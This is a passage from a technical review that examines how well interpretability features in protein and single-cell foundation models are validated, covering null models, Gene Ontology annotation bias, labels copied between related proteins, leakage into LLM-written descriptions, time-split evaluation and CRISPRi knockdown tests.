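Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, randomised the wiring instead of the labels. In 15 published networks built from pathways, they replaced the pathways with random groups and kept the number of connections the same. The random version did significantly better in three cases and did not differ significantly in the other 12. For P-NET, the AUROC was 0.899 with the real pathways and between 0.887 and 0.896 with three kinds of random wiring. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* also found that, for inflammatory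 bowel disease, wiring based on KEGG did no better than random wiring with the same number of connections.

Caranzano and colleagues also checked the genes that the networks ranked as important. In DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return, 21 of the top 100 features were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 when the pathways were random. Readers who saw only the first number might credit the pathways for the match, even though the pathways contributed almost nothing to it. The match could still be correct, because both versions received real patient measurements and could learn which genes were informative.

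These comparisons are strong evidence against the claim that pathway wiring improves prediction, but weaker evidence against the pathways themselves, because training may compensate for bad wiring. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks can prune false links. The databases may also be too incomplete to help. In the bowel disease study, only a third of the genes could be connected to any KEGG pathway.

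### What each null model keeps

A good null model removes the relation a finding claims and keeps everything else that could produce the same match. The table applies this criterion to six common null models.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture, inputs and extraction method | Everything the network learned | The match depends on training |
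| Frozen features | The trained network and its activations | The fitting of the features' directions or activation patterns | The match depends on well-chosen features |
| Shuffled labels | Inputs, architecture and how common each label is | The relation between inputs and labels | The score depends on that relation, not on the network's layout or a flexible method |
| Matched random gene sets | The size of the set and other chosen properties, such as degree | What the genes have in common biologically | The match is specific to this set |
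| Rewired reference | The number of links of each gene | Which genes are linked to each other | The finding matches particular links |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Architecture, data and early learning | Later learning | The match depends on what the network learned later |

How closely to match the random gene sets depends on the claim. *Peroxisomal interactome mapping enables network-based modelling of function and disease* tested whether disease-related proteins from the peroxisome, a small compartment of the cell, formed an unusually large connected cluster. It compared them with 1,000 random sets of proteins matched by degree, the number of recorded links each protein has. Without the matching, a large cluster might only mean that disease proteins have many recorded links.

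Partly trained checkpoints need the most care, because even an early checkpoint has already learned something. If a feature for zinc fingers appears after a tenth of the training and never improves, the network may have learned zinc fingers early. A match that grows during training is good evidence of learning, but a constant match is hard to interpret without also testing an untrained network.

### Null models that remove too much

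Many null models are too easy to beat because they scramble almost everything. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about how single-cell models arrange genes in their activations. One hypothesis was that scGPT arranges them in loops, perhaps reflecting feedback between genes. When the null model shuffled each activation value among the genes independently, the loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers for one lung dataset and in all 12 for a second lung dataset and for immune tissue. This shuffle destroys every correlation between activations, so almost any structure could appear significant against it.

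Kendiukhov next connected each gene to its nearest neighbours and rewired those connections while preserving degree. None of the 24 tests comparing the real and rewired networks was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops are real but depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. But if so, rewiring should have destroyed the loops, and the real network should have had more of them than the rewired ones. The result fits better with random networks of the same degree having about as many loops as the real one.

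A comparison can also be weak because of what it measures. *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow* tested methods that look for groups of proteins involved in a disease. Earlier work had found that most such methods gave no more meaningful results on real protein networks than on degree-preserving random ones. The newer study found that the groups changed a great deal after rewiring, and concluded that none of the methods relied on degree alone. That conclusion is fair, but groups can change without becoming less meaningful, so the earlier criticism could still be right.

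### Null models that keep too much

A null model is too strict if it keeps part of the real effect. Kendiukhov found that one measure of distance between genes in scGPT's activations helped identify regulatory pairs, raising the AUROC by 0.017. A stricter test compared only pairs with similar degree and similar co-expression, meaning how closely two genes' activity rises and falls together. The gain fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

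Co-expression is a confounder here, but it is also partly a consequence of regulation, since a protein's activity and that of a gene it turns on tend to rise together. Matching on co-expression therefore removes some of the real signal. This makes the test too strict for the claim that scGPT's activations contain information about regulation, but appropriate for the claim that they contain more than a simple table of correlations would.

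Adding biological information can cause the same problem. One of Kendiukhov's strongest results combined scGPT's arrangement of genes with TRRUST's record of which links activate and which repress. It beat its null models in every test. Adding information from STRING and Gene Ontology raised the improvement in AUROC from 0.094 to as much as 0.134, but eventually no group of tests passed. Kendiukhov attributes this to overlap between the added information and what the null models preserved, which let the null models account for more of the score.

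Kendiukhov's strictest audit required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every type of null model. About 27 of the 141 hypotheses had passed their main null model, but Kendiukhov estimates that fewer than 15 would pass this audit, mostly because of results in immune tissue. Passing is impressive, but a failure is harder to judge because the result may have failed against a null model that tested a claim nobody was making.

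Rewiring can also leave too much of the original wiring intact if the program stops early. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, studied an artificial network wired like part of a fruit fly's visual system. In an initial comparison, it learned to detect motion faster than a randomly wired network, but both had started from weights trained on the fly's wiring. The advantage disappeared when both started from random weights. The fly network still had slightly lower activity, but this difference disappeared when the comparison network preserved degree.

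The program made 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million links. Each swap changes two links, so at least two thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place. The final comparison therefore tested the fly's wiring against a mostly intact copy, so a tie is weak evidence that the specific wiring doesn't matter. Zietz and colleagues advise swapping until further swaps hardly reduce the share of original links. Dhiman acknowledges that the two networks remained partly correlated. The result about learning speed is safer, because the fly network's advantage in speed had already disappeared when it was compared with a fully random network.

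A network with biological wiring can outperform a degree-preserving rewiring of itself. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a network wired like a whole fly brain controlled a simulated fly's walking. On the sharpest turns, its angle error was 8.29, compared with 13.55 for a rewired version.

Degree is sometimes a real finding. Some transcription factors regulate far more genes than others, and a model that has learned which ones has learned some biology, even though a comparison with rewired networks won't show it. Zietz and colleagues suggest using degree as prior information where it is relevant and adjusting for it where it isn't. They also tested whether degree carries over between networks of the same kind. Degrees in protein networks drawn partly from the literature predicted the links found by systematic experiments no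 better than chance. For transcription factors and their targets, the AUROC was only 0.59.

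## Whether the reference is complete, unbiased and independent

A gene may have many links in a database because it does many things in the cell, or because many laboratories have studied it. Rewiring the network preserves its number of links in both cases, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. Which features match also depends on what scientists choose to study and on the common practice of copying a label from one protein to its relatives.

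### Genes that belong to hundreds of sets

According to *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* (2025), Gene Ontology links the gene for TGFB1, a signalling protein, to over 1,000 terms and the gene C6orf62 to two. Another 611 protein-coding genes have no terms. If curators had assigned the 39,906 terms at random, two genes with 1,000 terms each would share about 25 on average, while two genes with two terms each would share about 0.0001. So a feature with a few well-studied genes in its top 20 has many more chances to match a known term, whatever the feature responds to.

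In *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, Gillis and Pavlidis measured how far fame alone could go. They gave each gene *g* a multifunctionality score, which adds up its memberships in Gene Ontology groups and gives more weight to small groups. With *n*ᵢ genes inside group *i* and *N* − *n*ᵢ outside it:

$$\text{score}(g)=\sum_{i\,:\,g\in G_i}\frac{1}{n_i\,(N-n_i)}$$

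They ranked all the genes by this score and used that one ranking as the prediction for every function. The average AUROC was 0.90. This test is circular because the ranking came from Gene Ontology, but it shows how well a method can score without any information about a particular function. The ranking also averaged 0.76 across 4,069 sets of disease genes from outside Gene Ontology. For Alzheimer's disease it reached 0.78, compared with 0.74 for GeneMANIA, a program that makes predictions from protein interaction data.

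Real data partly reproduce this ranking, because genes with many annotations also tend to have many partners. On Gene Ontology groups, GeneMANIA averaged 0.70 using the protein interactions. Ranking the proteins by their number of partners gave 0.63, about two thirds of the improvement over guessing. *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) calls such predictions correct but generic, since a gene with many functions is more likely to have any given one.

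Gillis and Pavlidis propose two controls. The first tests a method on one group of genes by comparing its performance with that on 1,000 degree-preserving random networks. GeneMANIA's AUROC of 0.78 on one group was only just significant (p ≈ 0.035), while 0.67 on another was much stronger evidence (p < 0.001). The second is for a biologist with a single list of predictions. They recommend comparing the list with the multifunctionality ranking and distrusting it if the two are similar. An SAE study could similarly compare each feature's top 20 genes with random lists of equally multifunctional genes.

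The imbalance has grown over time. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if one gene has them all. For human genes in Gene Ontology, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. The average gap between two randomly chosen genes, which is twice the Gini coefficient times the average number of annotations, grew from about 1.7 annotations to about 10. These figures leave out genes with no annotations, and including them would make the inequality larger. Reactome's coefficient was lower, at 0.33.

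Haynes and colleagues blame a cycle that enrichment analysis helps to drive. An experiment produces a long list of genes, and researchers look for enriched terms and follow up the genes that carry them. Those genes then gain more annotations, while researchers ignore the genes that have none. Across 104 diseases and other conditions, the number of publications linking a gene to a condition had essentially no correlation (−0.003) with how strongly the gene's activity differed in patients. Researchers had good reasons for some of those links that gene activity wouldn't reveal, as with BRCA1 in breast cancer.

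They propose choosing genes by the strength of the molecular data. They linked PTK7 to lung cancer when it was still an "orphan" receptor, and a drug that targets it later shrank tumours in preclinical tests. Choosing genes this way would gradually make the databases less biased, but it doesn't correct a match that someone finds today.

The bias also favours some artefacts over some real features. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) reports that understudied genes tend to be less active and more tissue-specific. A feature that merely tracks the most active genes will therefore pick out well-annotated ones, while a feature for a rare process in one tissue may have no annotations to match. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* that enrichment analysis will probably miss many genes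 implicated in cancer.

### Features without a label

Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's features across the layers of ESM-2. The rest might be noise or biology that nobody has described yet.

Some are neither. One feature responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have already named but that has no Swiss-Prot annotation. Missing labels can also hide a perfect match. Suppose a feature is on at every binding site of some kind and nowhere else, but curators have labelled only a share *c* of those sites. Recall is 1, but precision is only *c*, so:

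$$F_1=\frac{2c}{1+c}$$

This falls below 0.5 when *c* is less than one third. The feature then counts as unmatched even though it makes no mistakes.

The reference for short protein motifs is small. The main database has only about 350 entries, each typically 5 to 30 amino acids long. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained an SAE with 40,960 features on a larger version of ESM-2, and 6,421 of the features were active on unbroken stretches of that length. They tested 270 of the motifs, excluding those with fewer than 20 labelled amino acids because so many features could match a small motif by chance. Only 146 features matched a motif with an AUROC above 0.9, which leaves about 98% of the 6,421 without a counterpart. Not all of these can be counted as candidate discoveries, because the training rewarded features for behaving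 similarly at nearby positions, so the unbroken stretches are partly a product of the SAE.

Adding a human expert doesn't make the reference complete either. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, trained SAEs on two single-cell models, scGPT and scVI. To find the genes behind a feature, they paired cells that activated it strongly with similar cells that didn't, replaced one gene's value at a time in the first cell with the value from the second, and measured how much the activation changed. An immunologist then tried to interpret 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which, and a program tested the genes for enrichment. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or the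 program.

Claye and colleagues suggest that some of these features may lie beyond current biological knowledge. That is possible, but failing to interpret a feature is equally likely whether or not this is true, so it isn't evidence of a discovery.

Retraining the SAE and scrambling the network's weights can help separate noise from learned biology. A more direct test is whether the positions that activate a feature share a measurable property in proteins that weren't used to find the feature.

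### Labels computed from protein shape

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried this with labels that need no curator. They used three-dimensional structures predicted by AlphaFold to describe the 21 amino acids around each position with 44 numbers, including how sharply the chain bends and twists and how many contacts it makes. For each SAE feature in the smallest ESM-2, they then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active.

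They scored the classifier by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly its average precision as the threshold loosens. Features are active at about 1% of positions, so guessing scores about 0.01. They also shuffled each feature's active positions within each protein 100 times and called a feature annotated if its real score was significantly higher than the shuffled scores, at a false discovery rate of 5%. The table compares the share of all features they could annotate in each of three layers. The last column is calculated from their results on held-out proteins.

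| Layer | Annotated by InterPro labels on positions | Annotated by geometry | Annotated by geometry, with PR-AUC above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 84% | 4% |
| 4 | 61% | 93% | 17% |
| 6 | 68% | 94% | 8% |

The last column shows that most of these annotations are weak, even though the third column seems to rule out noise. A classifier with a PR-AUC of 0.05 does five times better than guessing but is still wrong about most of the positions it picks. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and concentrate on scores above 0.3.

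The shuffle may also be too easy to beat. Many features are active on runs of neighbouring positions, and the shape of a 21-amino-acid window changes little from one position to the next. Shuffling breaks up the runs, so a feature could beat the shuffle just because its activations are smooth, much as smooth random brain maps matched gene categories. Sliding each activation pattern whole along the protein would keep the runs and give a fairer comparison.

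The stronger annotations can separate features that Swiss-Prot-style scoring would treat as duplicates. Four features in layer 4 all match the same InterPro label, for a domain found in certain kinases, but each is active on a different part of the domain, and the classifiers distinguish them by shape. Setlur and colleagues also applied the classifiers trained on Swiss-Prot proteins to 50,000 families of proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples, most of which have no annotations. In layer 6, 420 features had a median PR-AUC above 0.5 on these new proteins, which noise wouldn't produce. But the result is about where a feature is active, and a shared shape isn't enough to tell what the protein does.

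Geometry doesn't depend on the curators' preferences, but it isn't fully independent of ESM-2. AlphaFold predicts structures partly from patterns of variation among related sequences, and ESM-2 probably learns many of the same patterns. Setlur and colleagues acknowledged this circularity and checked a few proteins against experimental structures.

### Labels copied between similar proteins

Swiss-Prot has a more direct form of the same problem. Curators characterise one member of a protein family from experiments, then copy its annotation to uncharacterised members in other species with similar sequences (Expasy course material, 2022). Software does this too. HAMAP, for example, uses a profile of each family to identify its members and a set of rules to annotate them.

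UniProt lists 66.9% of Swiss-Prot's entries as "inferred from homology" and 21.2% as having evidence at the protein level. These figures describe the evidence that a protein exists, not the source of its functional labels. But binding-site labels appear in 226,887 entries, and only 122,069 entries of any kind have protein-level evidence, so at least 46% of the entries with a binding site describe a protein that nobody has directly observed. Their binding-site labels were almost certainly inferred from related proteins. The true share of inferred labels is probably higher.

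Gene Ontology relies even more on copying. *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* (2012) reported that less than 1% of its annotations were experimental and that most of the rest were inferred from similar sequences. Even manual curators may start from a BLAST search and check the alignment before they assign a term, according to *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation*.

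Suppose an experiment finds a binding site in one protein, and curators copy the label to 199 related proteins. A feature that is active at that site in all 200 gets a very high F1 score, but only one of the labels comes from an experiment. The matches with the other 199 show only that the feature and the curators' software group the same sequences together, so the score is poor evidence that the feature represents binding.

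InterPro, where Simon and Zou found the missing Nudix label, has the same weakness, because some of its member databases, including HAMAP, detect protein families from their sequences. It provides a separate check for labels missing from Swiss-Prot, but that check still depends on sequence similarity.

Using only experimental labels would solve this, but it would leave few labels for testing whether a feature detects a binding site. *Interactive Analysis of Functional Residues in Protein Families* (2022) found that 45% of Swiss-Prot's experimentally supported position labels mark chemical modifications and another 38% mark amino acids that someone has mutated, whether or not the mutation had an effect.

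Researchers can instead test on proteins without close relatives. In *AltereGO*, Amburn, Stempel and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict molecular functions from the activations of protein models. Of their 2,000 test proteins, 84% had no detectable relative in the training set. Copying the annotations of the nearest relative gave an F1 of 0.156, while a classifier on ESM-2's activations reached 0.532. The gap exists partly because copying can't predict anything for a protein without relatives. ESM-2 may also have been trained on unlabelled relatives of these proteins. Even so, its activations clearly provide more information than looking up the nearest labelled sequence. An SAE study could require its features to match on proteins like these.

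### Descriptions written by a language model

Using a language model to describe features can also make the validation depend on the reference. Simon and Zou gave Claude the Swiss-Prot information on each protein, including free text that their F1 scores couldn't use. When Claude later used its descriptions to predict activations on new proteins, they gave it the same kind of information about those proteins. If a feature responds to kinases and a protein is listed as a kinase in its entry, Claude can predict a high activation from the entry alone. The good predictions therefore show that the features follow distinctions in Swiss-Prot's text, including many without a formal label, but not that the descriptions are right where Swiss-Prot is wrong or has no information.

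Removing the text wouldn't fully solve this, because Claude was also trained on much of the literature that curators used to write it. It could recall a well-known protein's function from the name alone. A stricter test would hide the names and use proteins that biologists characterised after the language model's training ended.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use the same likelihood ratio that applies to matches to describe the general problem. Leakage, where the answer gets into the evaluation, raises the chance of a convincing result when the claim is false. Suppose 50% of real features and 0.5% of artefacts would pass a check without leakage, for a ratio of 100. If the answer leaks into one check in ten, and both kinds of feature pass a leaked check 90% of the time, the pass rates become 54% and 9.45%, and the ratio falls to about 6. Extra examples don't restore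 the ratio if they share the same leak. Polishing a description after the data are in doesn't restore it either, because that adds no new information about the protein.

### SAEs trained on the labels

Some methods put the reference into the SAE on purpose. Liu, Lei and colleagues, in *ProtSAE* (2026), reserve a set of features and assign each one a concept, such as a molecular function, before training. They then minimise:

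$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert^2+\lambda_{\text{annot}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}}+\lambda_{\text{axiom}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

The first term is the ordinary error in reconstructing the activations **x**. The second penalises wrong predictions of a protein's labels, and the third penalises arrangements that violate the ontology's rules, such as a rule that one function is a special case of another. The two λs weight these penalties.

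A classifier trained on the labels determines what each reserved feature responds to, and the reconstruction error can change only the scale. When the classifier predicts that a concept is present, the method also raises that concept's feature to at least the average activation of the unreserved features, so that the SAE can't leave it unused.

Liu and colleagues report that these features match biological concepts better than those of ordinary SAEs, which is expected because training rewarded them for matching. On new proteins, a match is evidence that the concept can be read from the activations, as with any probe, but not that the network arranges its information this way, because the arrangement came from the labels. ProtSAE may still be the better tool for someone who wants to control a particular function, and a match with one of the unreserved features, which had no labels, could still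 count as it would for an ordinary SAE.

### Scoring findings on later annotations

Predicting something that isn't yet in the reference avoids most of these problems. In a time-split evaluation, researchers freeze the SAE, the descriptions and the thresholds on a set date and list the resulting predictions about particular proteins. They later score the list only on annotations that curators added after that date. Nobody could have trained on those annotations, used them to choose features or copied them into a description, because they didn't exist yet.

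The best-known precedent is the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a recurring challenge in predicting protein function. The organisers publish a large set of protein sequences, and teams submit predictions by a deadline. Months later, the organisers score the predictions on the proteins that have gained experimental annotations since the deadline.

Researchers can also simulate the wait by restoring a database to an earlier state. *BLANNOTATOR* (2012), a study of function prediction for bacterial proteins, removed every BLAST match at least as new as the test protein's own annotation, then restored the earlier descriptions of the remaining matches. This would work for SAEs on ESM-2, which was trained without labels, provided that the researchers also chose the SAE using only the old release of the database. It wouldn't work if a language model trained on the later papers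 wrote the feature descriptions.

In a time split, only new labels with experimental evidence should count as confirmation. UniProt's November 2026 release added 332 sequences to Swiss-Prot and revised the annotations of 506,048 entries, far too many to reflect new experiments. The experimental labels will still favour well-studied genes, so the predictions should have to beat both a list that gives more functions to well-annotated genes and a list from BLAST.

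An unconfirmed prediction may still be right. As Amburn and colleagues point out, a missing annotation means the function is unknown, not absent. Results may also come slowly. If laboratories test 1% of the relevant sites each year, they would test about five of 500 predictions in the first year.

The existing record for interpretability features is thin. Simon and Zou present three features that pointed to missing Swiss-Prot labels. For two of them, InterPro entries confirmed that the Nudix motif and the peptidase S1 domain were somewhere in their proteins, but not that the features had found the right positions. The entries already existed, so the checks weren't time-split, and neither check was a new experiment. Simon and Zou also don't say how many apparent false positives they looked up. Two confirmations would be impressive if they had looked up three, but might be no better than chance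 if they had looked up 200.

The third feature led to the most interesting prediction. It is active in bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars, most of which have no labelled binding sites. In one enzyme that has labelled sites, they are right next to the positions where the feature is active. Simon and Zou used this to propose where the other enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, and they say the proposals still need validation. A laboratory could mutate the proposed positions in several of the enzymes, mutate equally conserved positions elsewhere as a control, and measure whether mutating the proposed positions reduces binding more.

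## Whether a correct label predicts the effect of an intervention

Laboratories have already run thousands of experiments that can test the labels on features in single-cell models. In CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), researchers lower the activity of one chosen gene (a knockdown) and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Kendiukhov matched Geneformer's features with databases and then checked them against knockdown data. About half of the features matched the databases, but hardly any of the results from the knockdown check matched known regulation.

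### Labels for 82,525 features

Kendiukhov trained an SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers, using 2,000 cells from K562, a leukaemia cell line. This gave 82,525 working features. Enrichment tests on each feature's top 20 genes matched 52.4% of the features to at least one entry in the five databases.

Few of those matches concern regulation. TRRUST accounted for only 0.8% of the features' roughly 340,000 significant enrichments, probably in part because TRRUST is small.

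Kendiukhov's method description gives the test, correction and threshold, but not the background gene set. If that set was every annotated human gene instead of only those K562 cells use, the 52.4% figure is probably too high.

The study doesn't report results for an untrained Geneformer either, so we don't know how many features would match without training. This control might show a less clear difference between the trained and untrained models than Simon and Zou's did for ESM-2. Geneformer receives each gene's position in the activity ranking, so a feature that responded only to early positions could respond to the most active genes in K562 cells, several of which may share a pathway.

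*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* includes a partial control. It applied an SAE to one layer of AIDO.Cell, another single-cell model, using blood cells. About 64% of the SAE's features matched a Gene Ontology term, compared with about 34% of the raw activations. If the match rate for artefacts were the same as for raw activations, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.9. But the raw activations also come from a trained network, so the comparison measures the SAE's contribution but not that of training. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, a blog post on the same work, notes that even a match with a term as vague as "cellular process" counts towards the 64%.

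### Features in knocked-down cells

For the second test, Kendiukhov chose 100 genes that other researchers had knocked down in K562 cells. Of these, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on 20 cells for each knockdown and compared the activations of layer-11 features with those in unperturbed cells. A feature counted as responding if its activation changed significantly and the effect size exceeded 0.5. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov used a Fisher test to check whether the top genes of the responding features included more of its known targets than expected.

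Ninety-two of the 100 knockdowns changed at least one feature, and the average was 2.54 out of 4,608. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) changed features that matched their known targets, short of the 30% that had been Kendiukhov's criterion for success.

Even the three may be due to chance. Kendiukhov doesn't give the significance threshold for the Fisher test, but suppose it was 0.05 without correction. If a factor has 10 known targets among 10,000 genes, a random list of 20 genes contains at least one of them about 2% of the time, so a single shared gene would be significant. With 2.54 lists per factor, about 5% of factors, or 2.4 out of 48, would pass by chance.

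The sample is also small, so the true rate is uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 48 is 1.3% to 17.2%, which makes a true rate of 30% very unlikely.

One possible explanation was that the SAE had been trained only on K562 cells. Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 and immune, kidney and lung cells, without changing Geneformer. At layer 11, 5 of the 48 factors now passed (10.4%, interval 3.5% to 22.7%). At the other three layers tested, 0, 4 and 1 factors passed. None of the five factors at layer 11 were among the original three, though two random selections of these sizes would have no overlap 71% of the time.

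Kendiukhov concludes that the bottleneck is Geneformer and not the SAE, but it could also be the cells. Geneformer's only information about a knockdown is the measured gene activity, so if a factor's TRRUST targets barely changed in K562, no feature could reflect that change. To tell whether the bottleneck is Geneformer or the cells, we would need to know how many of the 48 factors have measured gene changes that match TRRUST. If 40 do, Geneformer's features lost nearly all of the information, but if only four do, they lost very little. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made this comparison in their simulated cells.

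The 92% detection rate also needs a control. Repeating the comparison with 20 unperturbed cells in place of the knocked-down ones would show how often features appear to respond when there is no knockdown, but Kendiukhov doesn't describe doing this.

### Correct labels without regulation

Kendiukhov's explanation is that Geneformer has learned co-expression but not which gene controls which. Co-expression is enough to produce correct pathway labels. Imagine three genes, A, B and C, where each arrow means that one gene raises another's activity. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do B and C, and that A and C are related only through B. In a simple linear model, the correlation between A and C is then:

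$$r_{AC}=r_{AB}\,r_{BC}=0.8\times0.8=0.64$$

Three different wirings give exactly these correlations, but they differ in what happens after a knockdown of B.

| Wiring | Correlations (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Genes that fall when B is knocked down |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.64 | C |
| A ← B → C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.64 | A and C |
| A ← B ← C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.64 | A |

A network that learns by filling in hidden genes can predict B from A equally well in all three cases, so its training doesn't reward distinguishing them. An SAE may find a feature that is active on all three genes, and an enrichment test will match it with their pathway. The label is correct because the genes do belong together, but it would be equally correct however the genes were wired.

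This is even harder for transcription factors, because their effect depends on the amount and state of a protein, while single-cell data usually include only RNA. A factor's RNA level may therefore correlate only weakly with those of its targets, even though the targets' levels correlate strongly with one another.

In *Taking The Easy Way Out*, Hacohen, Bingham and colleagues report that models trained to fill in randomly hidden genes can reconstruct a hidden gene from a few correlated genes without learning the wider state of the cell. This supports the co-expression explanation, but it doesn't establish that co-expression caused the failure on these 48 factors.

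If the training data are the problem, training on knockdowns should help. Ota (2026), in *Central Dogma Transformer II*, trained a model on CRISPRi data from K562 cells and recovered the regulatory network of the transcription factor GFI1B with 6.6-fold enrichment. For five genes left out of training, predicted and measured knockdown effects had an average correlation of 0.84. This is encouraging, but the model also takes information about DNA as input, so it differs from Geneformer in more than its training data. A high correlation is also easier to get if most knockdowns change the same genes, so the fair baseline is to predict the average response to all the other knockdowns.

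### Switching features off inside the network

A knockdown changes the cell that supplies the network's input. Researchers can also leave the cell unchanged and change the network's activations, which tests how the network uses a feature, not what the genes do in a cell.

Kendiukhov set one layer-11 feature at a time to zero, let the remaining layers run, and measured how the output scores changed. The test covered 50 labelled features, with 200 cells for each. With a bar for an average and Δ for the change in a gene's score, the measure was:

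$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{annotated genes}}|}{|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other genes}}|}$$

The median ratio was 2.36 in Geneformer, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. In scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2, so switching off a typical feature affected its annotated genes no more than other genes.

Kendiukhov attributes the difference to a flaw in the scGPT test. The original expression values had not been saved, so every gene received a value of 1.0. This is a plausible explanation because scGPT normally uses differences in how active each gene is, and the test removed them. But it also makes the scGPT result little evidence either way until someone repeats the test with real values.

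The Geneformer result is weaker than it looks, because the labelling method partly guarantees it. Each feature is labelled by the genes on which it is most active, and setting it to zero has no direct effect at positions where it was already zero. Suppose a feature is active at 20% of the positions of its annotated genes and 5% of other positions, and switching it off always changes the score by the same amount. The ratio is then 4, even if the feature has no special role in predicting those genes. Repeating the test on unlabelled features, with their own top genes as the targets, would show how much of the 2.36 comes from this.

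The formula also averages the changes before taking the absolute value. If half of the other genes rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1, their average change is zero and the ratio becomes very large. The highest ratio, 114.5, came from a change of −0.208 at the annotated genes and about 0.002 elsewhere. A feature labelled for the mitotic spindle had a much larger effect, −2.799 at its annotated genes and −0.367 elsewhere, but a ratio of only 7.6.

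A correct description of when a feature is active can even predict the wrong direction for the effect of amplifying it. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, took 14 Geneformer features that were all more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, and amplified them fivefold. The three features in the last layer shifted the network's representation of every cell toward maturity, as their activity would suggest, but nine of the other 11 shifted most cells the other way. The direction of the shifts was largely consistent across cells, but their size was tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003 in cosine similarity.

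The same study found that features with related labels overlap in their effects. Switching off three such features together had, on average, about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Testing features one at a time can therefore give a poor estimate of how much the network depends on a pathway.

### Circuits with matching labels

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) extended the method from output scores to links between features. Switching off 120 well-labelled Geneformer features revealed 52,116 links to features in later layers. A link counted if the effect size exceeded 0.5 and the change had the same direction in more than 70% of cells.

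Both features had a label in 31,176 of the links, and in 52.9% of those they shared at least one database term. Kendiukhov calls this far above chance but doesn't calculate a chance level. It could be high, because the 120 starting features were chosen for having many strong labels. One DNA repair feature shares 113 terms with a feature it affects, so it must have at least that many. An average labelled Geneformer feature has about eight. If each of the eight had a 9% chance of also belonging to the starting feature, the probability of sharing at least one would be:

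$$1-(1-0.09)^8\approx0.53$$

This figure is only an illustration, because related terms tend to occur together, which would lower it. But it shows that 53% could be close to chance. Researchers could find the real chance level by keeping the starting features and replacing each affected feature with a random labelled one from the same layer.

Other results suggest that the percentage depends heavily on the labels. scGPT gave 53.0% despite its quite different architecture. With Geneformer and the multi-tissue SAEs, the figure was 68.8% for K562 cells and 68.5% for cells from other tissues, even though the latter produced far fewer links. Kendiukhov concludes that this coherence is a property of the SAE's dictionary and not of the cells, and suggests that the 53% reflects how the databases organise biology.

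Kendiukhov then turned the links into predictions about genes by pairing the top 10 genes of each starting feature with the top 10 of the feature it affected. He compared these pairs with measured knockdowns, and the predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 pairs.

The stated chance level is 50%, which is correct if the measured changes are evenly split between rises and falls. Otherwise it can be higher. Let *p* be the share of predictions that a gene will fall, and *q* the share of measured changes that are falls. Predictions that have nothing to do with the particular pairs of genes agree with the data at a rate of:

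$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

In Geneformer, switching off the first feature lowered the second in 80% of links. If 80% of the gene predictions were also falls, and 61% of the measured changes were falls, chance agreement would be about 57%, slightly above the observed 56.4%. The predictions could be split more evenly between rises and falls, but the result still needs a comparison with shuffled pairs.

The rank correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was only 0.038. It was highly significant because there were so many pairs, but it accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in ranks. For 36 of the 599 knocked-down genes, the predicted targets were enriched among the genes that responded (p < 0.05, uncorrected for multiple testing), compared with about 30 expected by chance.

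Agreement between models helped very little in predicting the effects of interventions. Geneformer and scGPT shared 1,142 links between biological processes, 10.6 times as many as with shuffled labels, but predictions based on the shared links had the right direction only 57.3% of the time. Both models learned from ordinary gene-activity data, so the links they shared could easily reflect co-expression rather than regulation.

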